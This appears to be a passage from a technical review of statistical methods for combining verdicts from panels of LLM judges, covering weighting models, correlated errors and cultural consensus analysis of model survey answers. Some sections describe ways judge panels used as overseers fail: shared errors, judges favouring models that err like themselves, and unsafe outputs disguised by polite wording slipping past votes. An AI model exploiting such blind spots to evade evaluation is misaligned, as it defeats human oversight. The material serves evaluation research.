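| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.718 | 0.705 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| First-factor weights | 0.534 | 0.556 | 0.717 | 0.708 | 0.446 | 0.435 |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

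Dawid and Skene's model did worse than the plain mean on all three benchmarks with 50 outputs, but better on all three with all the outputs. AGORA did best throughout, including against GLAD and MACE.

The third row weights judges by the first factor of their correlations, much like the informal version of cultural consensus theory. This method beat the mean in every comparison. It also beat Dawid and Skene's model on the small sets but not on the full ones, which is consistent with that model having more parameters to estimate.

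Ahn's theory helps explain the effect of sample size. One simulation used five true quality levels and a five-point scale, so Dawid and Skene's model was correct. The model still needed about twelve times as many outputs as the ordinal model to come equally close to the best possible accuracy. On a three-point scale, it needed three to four times as many. If quality is continuous, Dawid and Skene's model can't reach the best possible accuracy however many outputs it has, but with five judges this permanent loss was at most 0.004 in squared correlation. For a small panel, the number of parameters seems to matter more than the false assumption of fixed categories.

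The comparison on small sets is somewhat unfair to Dawid and Skene's model, because Ahn fitted it by plain maximum likelihood, whereas AGORA penalizes its discriminations and shrinks its correlations towards zero. Adding priors or using a hierarchical version of the model, which helped with sparse labels from human annotators, might have narrowed the gap.

AGORA's gains are also small. It beat the mean by 0.005 to 0.027, and on the full WMT22 set it beat the trimmed mean by 0.001. The trimmed mean has no model and drops the highest and lowest of the five scores. Most of the benefit comes from having a panel. On the full SummEval set, the ten judges used alone had an average correlation of 0.483. Taking the mean of five judges raised this to 0.543, and AGORA to 0.568. The choice of judge mattered more than either step, since the weakest judge scored 0.402 and the strongest 0.566.

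The gains were at least consistent, as AGORA beat the mean in 95% to 100% of the panels on each benchmark. Ahn reports p-values below 10⁻¹⁶, but these overstate the evidence because only 252 different panels of five can be drawn from ten judges, and all the panels rated the same outputs.

In another of Ahn's examples, the scores of five judges have correlations of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with true quality, and their errors are independent. The best weights give the strongest judge almost five times the weight of the weakest, yet they raise the panel's correlation with true quality only from 0.86 to 0.89, because averaging has already removed much of the error. Estimated weights would have an even chance of beating the mean here with 23 outputs and a 90% chance with 53.

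Weights matter much more when a panel contains useless judges. Ahn took panels of five or seven judges, added eight that chose scores at random, and had the enlarged panels rate 50 summaries. The mean's correlation fell from 0.523 to 0.410, while AGORA's went from 0.550 to 0.548. But random judges are the easiest kind to detect, because their scores don't correlate with the other judges' scores.

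### Judges that compare two outputs

Many developers ask judges to pick the better of two outputs. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use such comparisons to rank whole language models. Their version of the Bradley-Terry model multiplies the difference between two language models' scores by a discrimination parameter, γ, for each judge. Chhan and colleagues' β played the same role for simulated raters, but Xu, Tan and colleagues estimate γ from the comparisons. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use the same model with 1/σ in place of γ, and fit it to the probability that a judge assigns to each verdict.

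Qian and colleagues tested eight small open models as judges on SummEval. The panel's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.505 when judges were weighted by their estimated discriminations and 0.494 when they counted equally. The best single judge reached 0.504, so the weighted panel roughly matched it without needing human labels to find out which judge was best. Crowd-BT, the older model in which some of a rater's choices are reversed, reached 0.484.

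The estimated discriminations correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge matched human ratings, and at 0.90 with how rarely a judge contradicted itself by preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. Such consistency is good evidence against random choices, but a judge that always picks the longer summary is consistent too. Qian and colleagues suggest that their method can give more weight to a consistent judge who disagrees with the rest. But because the model has only one ranking, such a judge can gain weight only by pulling that ranking towards its own. They acknowledge that without an answer key, nobody can tell a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

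Xu and colleagues add confidence intervals for the scores. In their simulations, 95% intervals from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model contained the true scores less often as the number of comparisons grew. The intervals narrowed around the wrong values because the ordinary model assumes that all judges are equally discriminating. Xu and colleagues' description of such rankings as increasingly "confidently wrong" overstates the problem in their simulated design, where every judge is equally likely to compare any pair. A better language model still wins more comparisons on average, so with enough data the ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranks the language models correctly, although it misestimates the gaps between their scores.

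Xu and colleagues had ten judges compare answers from 20 models on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.9955 with the ranking from human votes, and the unweighted one had 0.9699. Swapping three pairs of neighbours in a ranking of 20 models would be enough to produce the first figure. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues count as a correction. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, with confidence intervals about 0.4 wide, so the judges' comparisons don't show which model was better.

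In another test, Xu and colleagues used only two strong judges and six weak ones. Weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but that ranking came from the weighted model fitted to the complete data, which favours the weighted method. Ahn avoided this problem by using human ratings as the reference. When Ahn turned the panels' scores into pairwise verdicts, adding a discrimination parameter improved the correlation with human ratings in five of six cases, by 0.001 to 0.015, and reduced it by 0.010 on the full WMT22 set.

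### Letting a model read the items

SkillAggregation also uses the text that the judges are rating. A small language model, usually GPT-2, reads each item and estimates the probability of each answer. Sun and colleagues fit this model jointly with each judge's sensitivity and specificity, training them to predict the judges' verdicts. They combine the model's estimate with the verdicts by Bayes' theorem, so the model acts as an extra rater, like the classifier in Raykar and colleagues' cancer study. In one version, a judge's sensitivity and specificity can vary from item to item, which allows for judges that are better at some subjects than others.

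Overconfident judges can gain too much weight in this procedure, so Sun and colleagues penalize (sensitivity + specificity − 1)², which Raykar and Yu used to identify spammers.

They tested the method on spotting invented facts in dialogue (HaluEval), deciding whether answers are true (TruthfulQA) and predicting which of two answers people preferred (Chatbot Arena). With judges of seven or eight billion parameters, the shares of correct verdicts were:

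| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 76.6% | 69.8% | 64.7% |
| Majority vote | 76.2% | 67.5% | 63.9% |
| Dawid and Skene | 76.8% | 67.8% | 64.7% |
| SkillAggregation, varying by item | 81.1% | 68.8% | 64.4% |

The large gain on HaluEval seems to come from GPT-2. When Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the majority's verdicts alone, it was right 78.8% of the time, more often than the majority it learned from. Invented replies in this dataset probably have features that a small model can recognize. On Chatbot Arena, where such features are harder to find, Dawid and Skene's older model did slightly better. With judges of about 70 billion parameters, SkillAggregation's lead over majority vote shrank to 4.0, 0.9 and 0.1 percentage points.

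The method still uses some human labels. Sun and colleagues used 250 labelled items per task to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and a few labelled examples to remove judges that performed no better than chance. With only 1,000 items to learn from, the results were noisy and didn't always beat majority vote.

A simpler remedy helped more on Chatbot Arena. Some weak judges tended to choose whichever answer came first, so Sun and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. This raised majority vote from 63.9% to 66.3%. SkillAggregation reached 66.9% with the same change, so some of its earlier advantage had come from correcting this bias. Running both orders doubles the number of judgments but requires no model of the judges.

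### Which verdicts to check

Even if a model of the judges barely improves the verdicts, it might show which ones a person should check. Dawid and Skene's model gives each verdict a posterior probability, ρ, and the entropy of that probability measures how uncertain the model is:

H = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

H is 1 when both answers are equally likely, 0.47 when one has a probability of 90%, and 0.08 when one has a probability of 99%. The probabilities are often too extreme, but H can still be used to choose which verdicts to check as long as it ranks the uncertain ones above the others.

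Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, used this entropy as one of four baselines for their own method, SCUR. On Chatbot Arena, a panel of 17 judges disagreed with the human preference on 34% of all items, but on 22% of the half with the lowest entropy. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the same selection lowered the error rate from 23% to 9%. On the smallest dataset, with 40 test items, the error rate hardly changed.

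On four of five datasets, the entropy of Dawid and Skene's posterior separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than the entropy of the raw vote split. A simpler measure, the entropy of the judges' averaged probabilities for each answer, did about as well or better on four of the five. Votes lose some of the information in those probabilities, since a judge that is 51% sure casts the same vote as one that is 99% sure.

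Dawid and Skene's model also gives the same posterior probability to every unanimous "A" verdict, so it can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones. To find verdicts that may be wrong, SCUR predicts each judge's vote from the other judges' votes and measures how badly the prediction fits. Where the data allow, it also estimates how much the judges' probabilities change when the answers being compared swap places or the instructions change. Among items with identical votes, SCUR ranked a wrong verdict as riskier than a right one 69% of the time, where chance is 50%.

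SCUR had the best average results on all five datasets, but its advantage over the entropy of the averaged probabilities was small on the three large ones. Its error rate in the safer half of Chatbot Arena was 19.5%, so a developer who accepted that half without checking would still accept a verdict contrary to the human preference on about one item in five.

### When the people disagree too

Nearly all of these results take human judgments as the standard, usually an average or majority of several people. Ahn shows when an average is good enough for comparing methods. Suppose the human average, h, is true quality plus random error, and the error has nothing to do with quality or with the judges' scores. Then

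correlation(score, h) = correlation(score, quality) × correlation(quality, h).

The last term is the same for every method, so noise in the human ratings lowers all the measured correlations but doesn't change the order of the methods. If that term is 0.7, methods with true correlations of 0.80 and 0.84 will have measured correlations of 0.56 and 0.59. AGORA's true advantage over the mean could therefore be a little larger than the measured one.

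The argument requires people to differ only by random error. Gao and colleagues make a similar assumption when they define the true win rate by the preferences of an "average human expert". They state that they assume such an expert exists. There was no such expert among the three psychiatrists who scored mental-health replies, because two of them applied different rules for the same score.

Suppose that raters apply one of two standards, A and B, which are unrelated to each other, and that each rater applies theirs without error. Three people rate every output, as in SummEval and Topical-Chat. The correlation of a method's scores with the average human rating then depends on who the three people are:

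| The method's scores follow | Two raters use A, one uses B | One rater uses A, two use B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard A | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Standard B | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| The average of A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Replacing one rater reverses the ranking of the first two methods. The third method does best with either group of raters, although nobody applies the standard it follows.

If most of the judges apply standard A, weighting judges by reliability will move the panel towards A. Whether this raises or lowers the correlation with the human average depends on how many of the three people also use A. AGORA's gains of 0.005 to 0.027 are small enough that this effect could account for some of them.

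People and judges can also share a bias. If both rate longer answers higher, the error in the human average is no longer independent of the judges' scores, and a method can correlate better with that average by giving more weight to the judges with the strongest length bias. A high correlation would then partly reflect the shared bias.

A useful check would be to compare each method with every human rater separately, which benchmarks that keep individual ratings already allow. If AGORA agrees more closely than the mean with each of the three SummEval experts, its lead doesn't depend on how many of them hold each view. If it agrees more closely with two experts but less closely with the third, its weights may be favouring one standard over another.

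## What happens when judges share the same errors

Suppose a panel has five judges, but four of them are the same model under different names. That model is right 70% of the time. The fifth judge makes its own errors and is right 80% of the time. If "safe" and "unsafe" are equally common and the four copies say "safe" while the fifth judge says "unsafe", the odds that the output is safe depend on how we count the copies:

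- As four independent judges: (0.7/0.3)⁴ × 0.2/0.8 = 7.4, a probability of 0.88
- As one judge: 0.7/0.3 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.58, a probability of 0.37

The second figure is the correct one, so the panel should follow the fifth judge.

In this example we knew how accurate the judges were, but Dawid and Skene's model has to estimate accuracy from agreement. It would estimate that the copies are perfectly accurate, as it did for the identical raters A and B. The fifth judge is the most accurate, but it agrees with the copies on only 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of items. The model would therefore estimate its accuracy at 62% and choose the copies' answer on every item.

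### How similar are the errors of different models?

Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, so a developer could put both on a panel and believe they were independent.

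On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Part of the reason may be that some wrong answers are tempting to any judge, but the panel is still wrong when its judges agree on one.

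Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. Their measure, CAPA, resembles Cohen's kappa but uses the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as its baseline. They also had nine judges mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

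### How many independent votes does a panel have?

Kohli converts the average correlation between judges' errors, r, into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A panel's effective size is the number of independent judges whose average would be as noisy as the panel's. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and decided whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gave the panel an effective size of 2.2. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would have an effective size of only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

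Newer measurements are similar. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found that 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Asking one model many times adds even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. With a correlation of 0.91, thirty answers from one model are worth 1.1 independent ones.

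Effective votes measure noise, so they can't be used to judge whether a panel is worth having. The panel in SynthAVE was more accurate than any of its members. In one dataset, Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best judge on 71.8%, but on two other datasets the best judge was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Dawid and Skene's model was right on 70.7% of items in the first dataset, slightly worse than majority vote.

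Kohli counts a verdict as an error if it differs from the majority of 100 people, and a third of the items were those people disagreed on most. If 55 people chose one answer and 45 another, nine judges who sided with the 45 would all count as wrong. But such cases explain only part of the correlation between the judges' errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

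Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps explain this. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

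p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 4.2% of false claims, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.26 lowers this only to 3.3%. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations within and between model families, respectively, when they read the models' judgments from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced joint errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activations, and raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

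Correlations between pairs of judges can also fail to show how often the whole panel is wrong. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of items and no two judges' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 4% of items. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No vote can recover the right answer to a problem that every model gets wrong. With so few problems, however, a handful of mistakes in the benchmark's answer key would change the result considerably.

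### Modelling which judges vote together

One response is to include the dependence in the model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model that physicists developed for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with one another. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j says "unsafe" and 0 if it says "safe". For outputs whose true category is y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

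exp(Σⱼ hⱼ(y)Jⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ Wⱼₖ(y)JⱼJₖ).

The first sum contains each judge's own tendency to label an output "unsafe". The second contains a coupling, W, for each pair of judges. A positive coupling makes the pair more likely to both choose "unsafe", and a negative one makes this less likely. If all the couplings are zero, the model is the same as Dawid and Skene's for two labels.

By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds that an output is unsafe are

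constant + Σⱼ [hⱼ(1) − hⱼ(0)]Jⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ [Wⱼₖ(1) − Wⱼₖ(0)]JⱼJₖ.

If the couplings are the same for safe and unsafe outputs, the last sum disappears and the best rule is a weighted vote, but with different weights from those for independent judges. In the copied-judge example, very strong couplings make the four copies count as one judge, so each copy gets a quarter of the weight that an independent judge with 70% accuracy would get. The probability that the output is safe is then 0.37, the correct value.

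If the couplings between judges differ between safe and unsafe outputs, whether two judges agree is itself evidence about whether an output is safe. The best rule is then quadratic because it includes products of votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that, in this case, rules that assume judges are independent can keep making errors no matter how many judges are added.

In one case that fits their theorem, half of all outputs are unsafe. When an output is safe, 70% of the judges say so. On four in five unsafe outputs, 90% of the judges say "unsafe", but on the fifth, which might hide its harm behind polite wording, 90% say "safe". Each judge is therefore right on 70% of safe outputs and 74% of unsafe ones. With 1,000 judges, a rule that assumes independence treats a 90% vote for "safe" as overwhelming evidence, so it gets a fifth of the unsafe outputs wrong. Adding judges would only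 raise the probability it assigns to the wrong answer. The best rule labels an output safe when about 70% of judges say "safe", and unsafe when the vote is more lopsided in either direction.

The theorem's best rule uses the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. From the votes alone, the developer would see three groups of outputs, with about 10%, 30% and 90% of judges saying "unsafe". The developer couldn't tell from the votes that the first and third groups belong together, because that conclusion depends on the form of the model.

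In practice, Balasubramanian and colleagues estimate the couplings from unlabelled votes with a version of the EM algorithm. They tested six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is accurate. The weighted vote in the table also uses weights from EM, but assumes independence:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
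|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

These are large gains for a method fitted without human labels, but it needs many outputs because it has many parameters to estimate. With six judges, the model has 13 parameters under independence and 43 with separate couplings. With 20 judges, it has 41 and 421. The toxicity result also depends on what counts as an error. A comment was labeled "toxic" if at least half of its annotators called it toxic, and for half of the comments, between 25% and 75% of annotators did. Some of the corrected "errors" may have been disagreements about what toxicity is.

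### Separating quality from length

Couplings describe which judges vote together but not why. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the judges respond to the same hidden features of an output. One is its quality, and the others are confounders, such as length or style, which affect the scores but aren't part of quality.

The method starts with the inverse of the matrix of covariances between the judges' scores. Each entry of this inverse reflects how two judges' scores are related once the other judges' scores are held fixed. Zhao and colleagues split it into two parts:

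- a sparse part, in which most entries are zero, for direct links between particular judges
- a low-rank part, which a few hidden factors can produce, for features that affect many judges at once

CARE-SVD, the version for continuous scores, extracts the factors from the low-rank part and weights the judges by how strongly each one responds to the quality factor. CARE-Tensor, the version for yes-or-no questions and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups that are independent given the hidden factors, and uses the groups much as Dawid and Skene's model uses three raters. It estimates the typical scores for each combination of quality and confounder, such as "good and long" or "bad and long". It then calculates the probability that an answer is good by adding the probabilities of the combinations in which it is good.

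The factors are unlabeled, so the method needs a rule for deciding which one represents quality. By default, Zhao and colleagues choose the factor that accounts for the most shared variation in the low-rank part. This assumes that judges as a group respond more to quality than to anything else. If that seems doubtful, they suggest using a small set of human ratings or choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly. The second option won't help if every judge likes long answers.

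Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmarks with panels of 11 to 20 small models. On the six with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the lowest average error every time. They report a reduction of up to 26.8%, which comes from comparing an error of 0.623 with majority vote's 0.851 on a dataset called UltraFeedback. Simply averaging the scores gave 0.686, so most of that gain didn't require a model of confounders. The results on the other six benchmarks varied more:

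| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | MACE | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 55.0% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 73.2% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 58.0% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 70.6% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

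Dawid and Skene's model beat majority vote by more than ten points on Summarize but trailed it by 15 on PKU-BETTER. On the two PKU datasets, the categories it found seem to have reflected something other than which answer was better or safer. A developer without human labels would have had no sign of this, because the model would have fitted the votes whether or not its categories matched quality or safety. CARE-SVD had the same problem on SHP, where it did little better than chance. CARE-Tensor beat majority vote on all six datasets.

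To identify the confounders, Zhao and colleagues compared them with features of the text. In a set of peer reviews, one confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with length. On PKU-SAFER, the confounder's strongest correlation with any feature they measured was 0.12, so most of what it represents is unknown.

Some judges share the error of accepting a reply that contains only an opening phrase, such as "Thought process:", even when they can see the correct answer. A majority of the panel accepted the "Thought process:" reply 67% of the time, and CARE-Tensor reduced this to zero. For a reply containing only "Solution", it reduced the rate from 56% to 37%.

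### When every judge makes the same error

CARE can detect a bias towards length because some judges are more biased than others. Suppose instead that every judge's score is 0.6 × quality + 0.6 × length + its own random error. The judges share a single factor, the sum of quality and length, and nothing in their scores shows that it has two components. If quality and length are unrelated and equally variable, the average score of a very large panel correlates at 0.71 with quality, and adding judges can't raise that correlation.

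Even when judges differ, their scores may not show which factor is quality. If five judges respond only to quality and five only to length, swapping the two groups would leave the pattern of scores the same. Shin and Sala (2026) prove a general version of this in *VoirDire*. When two independent, normally distributed factors affect a panel equally strongly, even an unlimited number of scores can't identify which direction is quality. If seven judges responded to length and three to quality, the factors would differ in strength, but the stronger one would be length.

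In the most extreme case, every judge makes the same mistake, such as believing that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. They would give the same answers if Philadelphia really were the capital. A method that uses only those answers must give the same result in both cases, so it can be right in at most one. Adding confusion matrices, couplings or hidden factors doesn't help, because they are estimated from the same answers.

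Logical contradictions can reveal some shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave 15 models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and such contradictions proved that at least 11% were. In the remaining errors, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which cannot be distinguished from a correct judgment using the answers alone.

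### Checking a few answers by hand

Human labels can test the assumption that judges err independently. If a person checks 100 random items from the copied-judge panel, the fifth judge will disagree with the copies on about 38 of them, and the copies will be right on about 14 of those 38. That is 37%, with a standard error of eight points, so even this small sample rules out the 88% accuracy that independence would imply for the copies on these items.

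Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, uses labels in this way on four benchmarks of paired answers, with panels of 38 to 174 judges and reward models. The first step combines the judges' votes into a probability, p, with weights that reflect how often each judge was right on the labelled pairs. The second step corrects this probability:

corrected p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a ln p + b ln(1 − p) + c)))

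Li fits a, b and c to the labelled pairs. The formula leaves p unchanged when a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0. It can also make an overconfident panel's probabilities less extreme.

The results without this correction show how overconfident a panel can be. Li scores probabilities by negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln of the probability given to the right answer. Lower is better, and always giving 50% scores 0.69. On JudgeBench, majority vote was right on 70.4% of the pairs, and its vote shares scored 0.57. Dawid and Skene's model was right on 70.9% but scored 1.68, much worse than always giving 50%. It gave many wrong answers probabilities close to 100%, as we would expect if it treated 38 related judges as independent.

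Li mainly argues that developers should keep weak judges and correct the panel's probabilities. In theory, adding a judge's votes can't make the best possible prediction worse, even if that judge is usually wrong. After correction, the full panel scored 0.006 on RewardBench 2 (lower is better), compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate judges. On RewardBench, the full panel needed 75 labels to reach 0.01, while the top five needed more than 300. The scores improved sharply at around 30 labels.

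These corrected scores are hard to believe. On JudgeBench, even majority vote improved from 0.57 to 0.023. Every pair where the right answer gets a probability below one half adds at least 0.69 to the total, so a score of 0.023 means that there can be such an error on at most 3% of pairs. Yet the same votes had picked the wrong answer on 30% of pairs, and the correction adds no information about any particular pair. One possible explanation is that the right answer had the same code in nearly every pair, so the correction could learn it without the judges. In that case, we could learn little from comparing large and small panels.

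The case for checking a few answers doesn't depend on those figures. In Kohli's study, human labels would have shown that a unanimous verdict deserves only about 91% confidence, but not which unanimous verdicts were wrong. Kohli also used human labels to weight the judges by accuracy, which raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

### Rewriting the answers

A developer who suspects a particular bias can test for it with Shin and Sala's method, VoirDire. The developer changes something that shouldn't affect the scores, such as an answer's length, its formatting or the order of two answers, and has the same judges score both versions. If the quality is the same, any consistent change in the scores comes from the bias.

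For each rewritten item, the changes in the judges' scores form a list, Δ. Averaging the products of these changes for every pair of judges gives a matrix, G, which records how strongly the judges react and which of them react together. VoirDire uses G twice:

1. It shrinks the part of the scores that responds most to the rewrites, replacing each item's list of scores, x, with x − αGx/λ. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of G, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction.
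2. It chooses weights, w, for which the combined score varies a lot between items but changes little when someone rewrites them. They maximize (variance of the combined score) / (wᵀGw + ρ|w|²), where ρ limits how extreme the weights can be.

The second step tends to give less weight to judges that react strongly to rewrites. These judges also tended to agree less with human ratings, though the strength of this relationship varied between datasets.

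VoirDire did better than the other label-combining methods on 11 of 12 datasets. On Yelp reviews, where judges guess how many stars a reviewer gave, the average error fell from CARE-SVD's 0.694 to 0.508. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 60.5% to 65.8%. CARE-SVD did slightly better on CivilComments, with 74.7% to VoirDire's 73.9%. In a separate test, adding emojis and formatting to answers changed VoirDire's combined scores by 0.30 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.42 for CARE-SVD and 0.51 for a plain average.

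The rewrites need no human labels, and 32 pairs for each type of rewrite were enough. But Shin and Sala used labels for 10% to 15% of each dataset to decide which types to keep and how strongly to correct the scores. For Yelp, they kept four of 30 types, using about 500 labelled reviews. That many labels would also be enough to fit weights for the 11 judges by ordinary regression. Their main comparison did not include that method, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rewrites and how much from the labels.

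Rewriting an answer can reveal only the biases someone thought to test for. Changing the length or format of an answer about Pennsylvania won't expose a judge's false belief about its capital. The developer also has to decide what shouldn't matter. If the developer treats length as a bias, VoirDire will reduce length's influence on the scores, even for people who consider brevity part of a good answer.

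## Cultural consensus analysis of language models' own answers

Language models can answer the survey questions that anthropologists and pollsters ask people. A consensus analysis of their answers might show how closely a model matches a population, or whether several models share an answer key of their own. Bob Carpenter, Passonneau's co-author, proposed this in an April 2023 blog post, *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory*.

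OpenAI trained ChatGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but Carpenter pointed out that people disagree about what those words require. Carpenter thought OpenAI had given the chatbot the outlook of a West Coast American liberal and could just as easily have picked another. He proposed giving ChatGPT the questionnaires that people fill in and applying consensus theory to its answers, much as political scientists place legislators on a scale by their votes.

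Carpenter says the theory goes beyond Dawid and Skene's model by allowing for more than one truth. In the 1986 paper, however, Romney and colleagues assume that all informants share one fixed answer key, and the model with several keys came in 2012. If most Americans don't share the outlook that Carpenter describes, a model with one key would give ChatGPT a low competence score, while a model with several keys could group it with the people who do.

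Readers raised two problems in the comments. One had asked ChatGPT what *Éléments de mathématique*, a famous series of textbooks, offers mathematics education, and ChatGPT praised it lavishly. When asked the same about Bourbaki, the pen name of the group that wrote the books, it gave a mostly neutral answer and warned that the approach doesn't suit every student. A competence score is hard to interpret if the respondent's opinion depends on which name the question uses. Carpenter agreed, and replied that wording affects people too, but much less. Another reader found that ChatGPT refused to choose an answer to a question about globalization from an online political test. Carpenter conceded that a researcher would have to "break it somehow" to get answers to such questions, and that those answers would probably be worthless.

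### Sixty rows of answers per country

Cultural consensus analysis estimates competence from agreement with other respondents, so a single chatbot's answers have to be analyzed together with those of people or other models. Krishna Pothugunta and John Lalor tried both in *Carefully Considering Culture*. They took 146 questions in 12 domains from the World Values Survey, which asks people in about 65 countries about subjects such as religion, migration and corruption.

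They chose ten countries by ethnic diversity, measured as the probability that two randomly chosen people belong to different ethnic groups. This probability is between 1% and 17% in the five countries they call single-culture (Japan, the Netherlands, Armenia, Greece and Germany) and between 49% and 66% in the five they call multi-culture (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru).

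Ten models, including GPT-4o, two Llama models and five Qwen models, each answered the questions for each country under six prompts. None of the models is among the strongest of 2026. Most of the prompts ask how "someone from" the country would answer, and one tells the model to play a citizen of that country. All six require a single number, which leaves little room for the refusals that Carpenter worried about. Pothugunta and Lalor treated each combination of model and prompt as one respondent, which gave them 60 rows of answers per country.

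They first added these rows to the answers of the country's own survey respondents and used a version of the informal consensus model. The first eigenvector of the table of correlations has one entry, v, for each respondent. They define

competence = |v| / (99th percentile of |v| among all respondents).

People had the highest average competence on well-being, political participation, migration, social trust and social norms. On some other subjects, such as economic values and corruption, at least one model scored higher than the average person. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a high score means closeness to the majority's answers, not better knowledge of the culture. A model can beat the average person by giving average answers, because people's answers mix shared views with personal ones. A respondent who gave the average answer to every question would match the answer key almost perfectly.

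The formula also discards information about the strength and direction of agreement. Because it divides by the 99th percentile, some respondents always score about 1, even if the sample has hardly any consensus. Someone whose answers correlate 0.45 with the key gets a competence of 0.5 when the most typical respondents reach 0.9. So does someone whose answers correlate 0.15 when the most typical respondents reach only 0.3. Taking the absolute value is riskier, because a negative loading, which normally indicates that a person's answers run against the key, becomes a positive competence. A model that read a scale backwards could therefore look like a good representative of the country.

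### Three patterns

Pothugunta and Lalor then analysed the models and the people separately. Each analysis produces its own key of weighted averages. They compare the two analyses with two measures:

- Consensus consistency is the share of questions on which the two keys agree after rounding to the nearest option.
- The difference in variance explained is the first eigenvalue's share of the total among the models, minus its share among the people. A positive difference means that the models agree with one another more than people do.

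These are the averages for five of the domains:

| Domain | Consistency, multi-culture | Difference, multi-culture | Consistency, single-culture | Difference, single-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.80 | +0.23 | 0.88 | +0.12 |
| Religious values | 1.00 | +0.17 | 0.80 | +0.18 |
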